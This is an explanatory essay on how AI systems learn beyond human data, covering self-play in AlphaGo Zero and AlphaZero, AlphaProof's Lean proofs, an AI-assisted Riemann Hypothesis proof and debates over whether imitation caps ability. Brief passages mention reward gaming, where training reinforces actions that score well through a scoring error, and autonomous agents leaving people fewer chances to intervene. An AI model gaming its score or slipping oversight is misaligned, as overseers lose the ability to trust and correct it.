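# AI that learns beyond human data: what it can discover and what people can check

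## Training data, trial and error, and what "beyond human data" means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. The language models behind chatbots learn mostly from human writing, such as books, web pages, computer code and forum arguments. But a program can also learn from games it plays against itself, from attempts at a proof that a computer marks right or wrong, or from measurements of nature such as DNA sequences. Some AI systems have discovered things that no person knew. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Computers confirmed every step before the mathematician himself had mastered the material. How far people can rely on such a result, or on the system that produced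 it, depends a good deal on how the system learned.

### Learning to predict and learning to score

The first stage in building a language model is *pretraining*. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across a very large body of text. Each adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and becomes very large as *p* approaches 0.

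That penalty has a consequence which is easy to miss. Suppose the words "the capital of Australia is" occur a thousand times in the text, and that "Canberra" follows in 900 cases and "Sydney" in 100. The lowest average penalty goes to a model that outputs 0.9 and 0.1. A model that puts everything on the true answer does worse. Pretraining pushes a model to match what people wrote, mistakes included, in the proportions in which they wrote it. (This doesn't reduce to counting words. Most long passages occur only once, so there is no tally to store, and a model whose parameters capture some grammar or arithmetic will predict better than one whose parameters don't.)

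A model's *training distribution* is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appears. For example, Evo is a family of models that predict the letters of DNA much as a language model predicts words. According to the review *From rules to foundation models*, the first Evo learned from the genomes of microbes without a cell nucleus and of the viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 added organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals. A mouse gene was therefore outside the first model's training distribution but is within the range of the second's. Frequency matters because a model gets little practice on rare material, such as a language with few pages on the web. An output can also be new and still fall inside the distribution. If a model adds 48,213 and 7,706, that exact sum was probably not in its training data, but many similar ones were.

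Pretraining is a form of imitation, since the target is text that somebody wrote. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a system to get a high score. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in the field, defines it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score (the reward), and adjusts so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action or even know what it is.

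The board game Go offers a clean comparison of the two. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of human experts. The other, inside a program called AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself (self-play), with the win or loss at the end of each game as its reward. The first network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its own first 24 hours of training.

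Reinforcement learning can still depend on human judgment. The reward may come from a person who looks at two answers and picks one, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They favour *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens in the environment, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material. In practice, developers combine reinforcement learning with human data. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error.

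### Superintelligence

A *superintelligence* is an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything minds do. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also guessed that the machine would contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does.

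Good's definition requires a machine to outdo people at "all" intellectual activities. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any person at Go but could do nothing else, so it was superhuman at Go without being close to superintelligent. The definition also doesn't specify where a machine's knowledge must come from. A machine that had learned only from human books would qualify if it outdid everyone at everything. Learning without any human data isn't enough to qualify, because a machine that learned that way might be an expert at only one board game.

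### Three senses of "beyond human data"

People use the phrase "beyond human data" for at least three different claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is about the *source*, that the data did not come from people. The second is about the *result*, that the system produced a move, a molecule or a theorem that no person had produced. The third is about the *ideas*, that the result rests on concepts that people lack or cannot follow even with help. In *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the Go program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is a fair description of the source, but finding out whether the program's moves and ideas were new requires examining them.

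AlphaGo Zero went beyond human data in the source of its training games, but only partly in what it learned from them. In its first training run, it generated 4.9 million games in roughly three days and used no human games, though people supplied the rules and designed the network. Silver and colleagues tracked when the standard corner sequences of professional Go appeared during training. The program first found several that professionals already knew, and only later shifted to variants that nobody had known.

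People lacked some of the ideas but could apparently learn them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play rose significantly after such programs appeared, and the study attributes part of the rise to players making more novel moves. Better moves don't prove understanding, because a professional can memorise an opening without knowing why it works. Still, it would be strange if ideas that people couldn't understand at all spread through human play.

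The DNA models meet the source criterion for a different reason. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* puts Evo 2's training set at over 128,000 genomes and 9.3 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Evolution produced those sequences and people measured them, though people also chose which organisms to measure, so human interests still shape the training distribution. Evo 2 learned to imitate the sequences by prediction, so it needed no trial and error.

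A genomic language model sometimes only reproduces what biologists already know. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave earlier Evo models part of a gene that varies little between microbes and had them fill in the rest, so a correct answer was a gene biologists already had. The researchers also used stretches of DNA as prompts for novel genes. A novel gene is a new result if it works, but researchers have to test that in a laboratory. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned new ideas about biology. About 98% of human DNA does not code for proteins, and biologists are still working out what much of it does. A network with a good prediction score on those regions might have learned patterns that biologists haven't named, or only patterns that are already in textbooks.

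The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is almost the opposite case. Alpöge (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's language model. Claude was pretrained on human text, and Alpöge describes the argument as derived from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used to settle an analogous problem. The proof therefore doesn't go beyond human data in its source, or does so only in part, since such models also go through reinforcement learning. It clearly does in its result. Nobody could yet say whether it does in its ideas. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide posted two days later, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. This is evidence that people had not followed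 the proof after two days, but it doesn't show that they can't. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments fairly soon.

The case also exposes a gap in one of Silver and Sutton's arguments for learning from experience. They write that new theorems "cannot be captured by existing human data". If they mean the results themselves, this is true almost by definition, because existing data doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved. But it may still include the ideas needed to prove them.

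### Checked, understood, taken on trust

If an AI system produces something new, what a person should make of it depends on their relationship to the claim.

A *checked* claim has passed a test that could have shown it to be false, whether or not anyone can explain why it is true. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston imagines a new toaster that comes with a sixteen-page manual. The owner ignores the manual and plugs the toaster in to see if it works. If the bread browns, the toaster has passed a test that a broken one would fail, even if the owner knows nothing about heating elements.

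A claim is *understood* when a person can follow, explain and reuse the reasons for it. For example, two piles that each contain an odd number of socks have an even total, because pairing the socks in each pile leaves one over, and the two leftover socks make a pair. The same reasoning shows, without any counting, that three odd piles have an odd total.

A claim is *taken on trust* when a person accepts it because of the source's record, without checking it directly. For example, a patient swallows the tablet a pharmacist gives them because pharmacists have a good record of giving out the right one.

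Whether someone understands a claim, has checked it or takes it on trust varies from person to person. A theorem's author can understand it, a referee can check it, and everyone else can take it on trust.

As Thurston points out, mathematicians cite papers they have not read in full, so they already rely on proofs they have not completely checked themselves. In the 1970s Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes a 1979 argument by the philosopher Tymoczko that belief in the theorem rests on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. On that view, a computer's check still requires some trust. More checks can reduce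 the trust needed. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, that all accepted the same file.

Checking a proof, however many times, does not by itself give people an understanding of it. Thurston thought that the controversy over the four colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) hails the verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and expects an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, goes further and holds that knowledge in the full sense exists only when someone understands. One of his reasons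 is that nobody can use a theorem without knowing what its hypotheses mean and when they hold. That is right, but it requires understanding only the theorem's statement. An engineer who understands the statement, and knows that the proof has passed a sound check, can build on the theorem without knowing why it is true.

If people cannot follow a system's ideas, they can only check what it reports or trust it. What the system does is a separate worry, which Silver and Sutton acknowledge even though they want more learning from experience. They write that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human modes of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits, including a reward that people can correct when they notice something going wrong. Good had put the value of an ultraintelligent machine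 above that of any human genius, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could do harm instead of good.

This leaves three questions. Can systems that learn from experiments, measurements and their own trials find knowledge that people did not have? Can people check findings that they could not have made themselves and perhaps cannot follow? And does the gain in ability reduce people's control?

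## How systems learn from their own trials

AlphaGo Zero's only feedback was whether it won or lost. That is not much to learn from, because a game of Go can run to more than two hundred moves and the result doesn't show which of them were good. To deal with this, Silver and colleagues had the program look ahead before each move, then trained it to guess what the look-ahead would find without doing it.

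### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has two working parts: a neural network that judges a position at a glance, and a search that tries out continuations. The network computes

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *s* is the position, including the last few moves, and *f* is the network. Its output **p** lists a probability for each move the player could make. Its output *v*, a number between −1 and +1, estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. Neither output is informative before training.

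The search uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps choosing the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *k* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gave the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times simulations have chosen it, and *N*(*s*) is the number of times they have chosen any move from that position. The constant *k* sets how much the search explores. The sum favours moves with good results so far and adds a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits. The bonus falls each time the search tries the move, so a move the network rated highly soon needs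 good results to keep being chosen.

When a simulation arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program adds the position to the tree and works its *v* into the average *Q* of every move on the way there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then picked a move according to the visit counts:

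*π*(*a*) ∝ *N*(*s*, *a*)^(1/*τ*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", *π*(*a*) is the probability of playing move *a*, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. With *τ* = 1, the program has a 50% chance of playing a move that got 800 of the 1,600 visits. As *τ* approaches 0, it always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used *τ* = 1 for the first thirty moves of each training game, to vary the openings, and a value close to 0 after that. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search would occasionally try moves to which the network had given very low probabilities.

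### Learning from the search

The program plays both sides of a game in this way and scores the final position by the rules. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with three parts: the position *s*, the search's probabilities *π*, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

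The term (*z* − *v*)² pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The sum over all moves *a* pulls the network's probabilities *p*(*a*) towards the search's. The remaining term discourages extreme parameter values, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. In that term, *θ* stands for all the parameters, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a constant (0.0001).

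Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and makes 70% of its visits to that move. The update raises the network's probability for that move, and probably for similar moves in similar positions. The next search starts from a better guess, so it runs fewer simulations on bad lines and produces a better target for the next update.

The sum in this loss is the same kind of penalty as the −log *p* of pretraining, but the target is the search's choices instead of the human's next word. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same formula to train a comparison network to imitate human experts, setting *π* to 1 for the expert's move and giving the game's result less weight. Imitation and self-play can therefore use almost the same training method. The difference is that imitation takes its targets from a fixed database of human games, while self-play takes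 them from the search, whose choices improve as the network does.

This works even from a random start, when the network guiding the search is useless, because the program knows the rules and can exactly score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Presumably the network first learns to judge positions that are nearly finished, and then earlier positions from which the search can reach those. After three hours of training, the program grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and by 70 hours its games involved several battles at once. It didn't always learn in the same order as people, who learn "ladders", a capturing sequence, almost at the start. The program learned them much later in training.

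The search matters even after training. Silver and colleagues rated players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, but its network scored 3,055 without the search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this design unusually well. Its rules are the same all over the board and don't change when you rotate or reflect it, so AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards and castling differs between the two sides of the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the rotations and reflections, allowed for draws, and used almost the same settings for Go, chess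 and shogi (Japanese chess). They also dropped AlphaGo Zero's safeguard of generating games with its best network so far until a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games. Their new program, AlphaZero, updated one network continuously.

The table gives the training runs and the results of 100-game matches. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master is a later version that won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion chess and shogi programs.

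| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
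| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

The hours are a little misleading because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The number of games is a better measure of how much practice it needed. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so even the shortest run in the table equals more than 25 such lifetimes.

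Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on AlphaGo Zero, concluded that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The most relevant evidence is AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. However, Master also relied on board features that people designed by hand, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap between the two systems was due to the human games.

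AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network steers the search towards promising lines. They also suggest that AlphaZero benefits from averaging many evaluations, because the errors tend to cancel. Stockfish instead assumes the best reply at every step, so one badly wrong evaluation can pass up the search tree and determine the move.

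According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so the chess network could not play Go. People supplied the rules, a grid-shaped representation of the board, and a limit on the length of games, but no examples of good play. AlphaZero still found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings on its own.

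### Move 37

AlphaGo Lee, which had learned from people, made the most famous move by any of these programs. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul and won four. The famous move was the 37th of the second game, when it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would hardly ever play there so early, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in ten thousand.

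AlphaGo could make that estimate only because developers had trained one of its networks to predict the moves of human experts. The same network also guided its search, but the selection rule, which was almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's, still allowed the search to try such an unlikely move. If simulations have already chosen moves from a position 10,000 times, √*N*(*s*) is 100. A move with a probability of 0.0001 and no visits then gets a bonus of *k* × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01*k*. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 5,000 visits gets *k* × 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, which is also about 0.01*k*. With enough simulations, the search therefore tries the unlikely move, and if the positions it leads to look good, its rising average *Q* can outweigh its low probability.

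*Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), published by Lightspeed, an investor in Silver's new company, says that two thousand years of Go scholarship had dismissed the move and credits it with winning the match. That is too much credit for one move in one of five games. AlphaGo did win that game, but the win is weak evidence about any single move in it. Move 37 does show that a program trained partly on human play can find a good-looking move that its own model of human play rates as very unlikely, but not that the human games were limiting the program.

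### Proofs and programs in place of games

The loop also works without an opponent, as long as the system has something to try and a way to score the attempt. Mathematics meets both conditions when proofs are written in a language a computer can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The statement still to be proved corresponds to the board position, a step in the proof to a move, and a complete proof that passes Lean's checks to a win.

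A program that learns this way needs many theorems to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, reports that its developers used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements without proofs. AlphaProof then learned to find the proofs by reinforcement learning, according to Nature Asia (2025). Apart from the human proofs it started from, its training proofs came from this practice.

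There can be many more statements than problems because one problem can have several translations, some of them wrong. For training this does surprisingly little harm. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and a proof of it that Lean accepts is still a correct proof of something, so the program can learn from it. (It would matter a great deal to somebody who wanted the answer to the original problem.)

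In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the four. Google DeepMind (2024) equated the combined result with a silver medal. AlphaProof relied on much more human material than AlphaZero did: the starting proofs, the million problems, and a translator that had learned from human text. But it had no human solutions to most of the theorems it practised on.

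*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes a step further by having a language model propose small programming tasks and then try to solve them. The tasks come in three forms, which can be illustrated with a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item.

- In deduction, the model gets the program and an input, such as 3, 1, 4, and must work out the output, which is 1, 3.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output 1, 3, and must find an input that would produce it. Here 3, 1, 4 is right, but so is 3, 1, 9.
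- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program.

A computer can mark all three by running code. It also checks each proposed program before the task enters the collection. The program must run without errors, avoid unsafe operations, and give the same output every time, because a program with random output would have no fixed answer to mark against. Earlier tasks serve as reference examples for later proposals.

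The "zero" in the name means that people wrote none of the tasks the model trained on in the loop. The model was pretrained, so it could already program before the loop began, a skill it had learned largely from code people had written. People also chose the three forms of task and the checks. AlphaZero started from random parameters and came much closer to using no human data, but it had only a board game to learn.

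### What the loop needs

All these systems depend on fast trials. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours because it could compute the result of each move. If each trial were a laboratory experiment that took a day, running the same number one after another would take about 120,000 years. Speed also matters within a single decision. The search works out the consequences of 1,600 imagined continuations before making one move, which is possible only with a program that reliably predicts what each move leads to. For Go, Silver and colleagues could use the rules of the game to make these predictions.

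The score also has to be hard to game. Otherwise training will reinforce actions that scored well only because of a scoring error. In Go, the rules determine who won. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows, and running a program shows what it outputs. But none of these scores measures whether the task was worth doing. A system that invents its own tasks could keep improving at puzzles that interest nobody, even if every score is correct.

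Finally, the tasks have to get harder as the learner improves. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game, and a score that is always −1 doesn't show which moves were less bad. A champion also learns little from always beating beginners. Self-play avoids both problems because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. *Absolute Zero* gets a similar effect through the reward for proposing tasks. A task that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75, one that it solves in half earns 0.5, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. With AlphaProof, the range of 80 million statements probably helps, since some are easy enough for a weak prover and others are out of reach until it has improved.

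Go meets all three conditions, and so does a lot of mathematics and programming. Medicine and economics mostly don't. A trial of a new drug, for example, is slow and expensive, and a patient may recover for reasons unrelated to the drug.

### A simulated world for all knowledge

One way to extend the method to everything is to build an artificial world in which trials are easy to run. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and its successors, left Google DeepMind to pursue this at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which was Europe's largest first investment round to that point. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence, and it is committed to using reinforcement learning to do so.

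The plan is more radical than AlphaProof or *Absolute Zero* because it leaves out the pretrained language model. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write that the company is building a "superlearner" that will acquire all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs: "No pre-training. No imitation." This is a statement of ambition, and Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in the company. The reasoning behind the plan is Silver and Richard Sutton's argument that human data limits what a system can discover.

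The forecasting site FutureSearch has pieced together more of the plan from interviews. The company intends to place agents in open-ended simulated worlds, which it calls "crucibles", to learn to achieve goals and work together. Robots and other physical uses will wait until there is a lot of evidence from simulation. In October 2026 Silver predicted "extremely strong evidence" within a year that the company was on track. The computing power for this is still arriving. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company had chosen Google Cloud as its supplier, and FutureSearch expects a large cluster to be fully running around the end of the year.

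FutureSearch found no technical papers or benchmark scores from the company as of late November 2026. It estimates a 22% chance that the company will have no major public result by the end of 2028, and it expects a first result to come most likely in games or simulated environments. Such a result could be impressive and still leave the main question open, because AlphaZero has already shown that self-play can work in a world whose rules people have written down.

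Sutton agrees with Silver that systems should learn from experience, but he has become a critic of this part of the programme. He has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that synthetic data, meaning data that a program generates, is "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator or agent. A simulator must leave things out, so an agent trained inside it will learn to exploit a world that differs from the real one. An agent also can't learn everything in advance, and has to keep correcting its approximations as it meets new situations. Sutton therefore wants agents that never stop learning. The main technical obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills while acquiring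 new ones, a problem he regards as "totally curable".

The objection doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero. A computer's version of Go leaves nothing out, because Go consists of its rules. Much the same is true of proofs in Lean. But a simulated cell or economy contains only what its builders knew or extracted from data. An agent trained in such a simulation can discover consequences of the rules that nobody had noticed, and there may be many, as Go players found out. It has no way to learn that the rules themselves are wrong. If the builders programmed Newton's theory of gravity into a simulated solar system, no amount of practice there would reveal that Mercury's real orbit differs slightly from the one the theory predicts.

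Silver's side can reasonably reply that a training world doesn't have to be an accurate copy of ours if the agent learns there how to plan, experiment and work out unfamiliar rules, because it could then apply those skills to real measurements. Whether such skills carry over is an empirical question, and Ineffable has published nothing that helps answer it. Sutton's alternative, learning from experience of the real world, avoids the errors of an inaccurate simulation. But real events can't be sped up, so an agent that learns only from them can't run the millions of quick trials that made AlphaZero possible.

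## Whether human data sets a ceiling

Ineffable Intelligence's plan to leave out the pretrained language model makes sense only if human data holds a learner back. Silver and Sutton argue that it does, from four premises:

- Good human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use most of the sources that could still improve a strong system.
- Imitating people cannot yield what no person knows.
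- Human raters cannot reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. This puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system that learns from their ratings.
- Experience has no such limit, because a system that gets better also generates better data for itself.

A shortage of human data would by itself only slow progress. The argument for a ceiling depends mostly on the claim about imitation, because if that claim is true, even an endless supply of human text wouldn't take a system past what people know.

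### How much is left in human text

Silver and Sutton give no estimate of how much good data remains. They write that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data" is slowing, but the progress of the leading models can't show whether they are right, because those models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on human text.

How long the supply lasts also depends on how much a model can learn from each page. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained only on English text from before 1931, which has to be transcribed from paper. Conventional scanning software garbles this text. For the same amount of computing, models trained on the software's transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Levine and colleagues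 also estimate that they could expand their collection from 260 billion tokens to well over a trillion. So some human text is still unused, and models could learn more from some of the text already used. But Silver and Sutton are talking about data that would improve a strong system at mathematics, and they probably don't mean old newspapers and etiquette manuals. Their premise is plausible for expert material but unproven for human text as a whole.

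### Beating every expert by averaging

Silver and Sutton support the claim about imitation with a thought experiment. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. If trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago, it might have explained the problem in terms of God, and if trained on reasoning from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton write that a system that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

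Yet an imitator can outperform every person it imitates. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one expert's error makes the others no more likely to err. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is better than any of the voters. With 101 such experts it is right about 98% of the time. (This works only if each expert is right more than half the time. Three experts who are right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.)

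A language model can take such a vote implicitly. If 60% of the experts in its training data answer "yes" to a question, pretraining pushes the model to give "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that picks its answers with those probabilities is no better than the average expert. But developers can lower the temperature, which favours the most likely answer just as it favoured AlphaGo Zero's most visited move. At *τ* = 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer, "yes", about 98% of the time.

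Shared errors limit how much a majority vote can help. If all three experts learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each expert alone. If a common misconception makes every expert wrong on 30% of the questions, and their other mistakes are independent, a majority vote can't get more than 70% right, however many experts vote.

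Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea on chess, with models that are tiny by today's standards. The models learned to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess, without being given the rules or shown a board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a weak amateur level, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at three of its settings. With the temperature close to zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, better than any of the players they learned from.

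Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensible moves but make different blunders from one another.

The model limited to 1500 did not outperform its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest this is because a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The games of 1500-rated players all lack the knowledge that only stronger players have, so no vote among them can recover it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

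Averaging can also combine the strengths of people who are good at different things. If each expert is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere, a low-temperature imitator can provably beat every one of them on questions from several areas. So imitation doesn't limit a system to the best person's performance, though it may still limit the system's ideas, since averaging can't produce an answer that no expert ever gives. But a model that has learned a general method, such as long addition, can apply it to cases that nobody has worked out.

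### Ratings and practice

Silver and Sutton's objection to human raters applies only when people judge an action before seeing its results. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward in their sense, but an expert who grades the recipe doesn't. Commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake would have marked it down, while a reward based on the result of the game would have counted in its favour. Even when people rate actions in advance, the limit is what they can recognise as good, which may be well above what they could have thought of.

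The claim that experience grows with the learner is true of AlphaZero, whose opponent was always as strong as itself. Language models have benefited less readily from practice. The research group Epoch AI tests whether they improve by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models seemed to struggle to learn from experience. Less than five months later, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had become the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The weakness reported in July was therefore not permanent, though ten playthroughs of one game can't show that the improvement would continue indefinitely.

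### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Most leading language models go through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, often with an automatic checker that marks their answers. The second stage may give them new abilities. It may instead only help them more reliably use what they learned from human text, in which case human data might still set their ceiling.

Researchers investigate this with a measure called *pass@k*, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

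pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@100 of about 63%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@*k* with a large *k* measures whether it can solve it at all.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original, or base, models solved more when allowed many.

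A toy case shows how training can make a model worse in this way. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, while its average pass@100 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Training made one successful approach more likely at the expense of others, including the only one that could solve the second problem.

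A high pass@*k* can be misleading when answers are short. Random guessing, for example, will almost certainly hit a single-digit answer within a hundred attempts. But Yue and colleagues also examined the trained models' reasoning and concluded that the base models could already produce it. They therefore see the base model as the limit of what this kind of training achieves. In contrast, they found that a model can acquire new patterns of reasoning through *distillation*, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger model.

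The finding matters less for long tasks than it might seem. Language models normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle a base model could produce any proof, right or wrong. The practical limit is how many attempts it would need to produce the right one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰, and no computer could make that many attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes about 37%. Even if the training only brought out what was already there, the model can now do something that it couldn't do in practice before.

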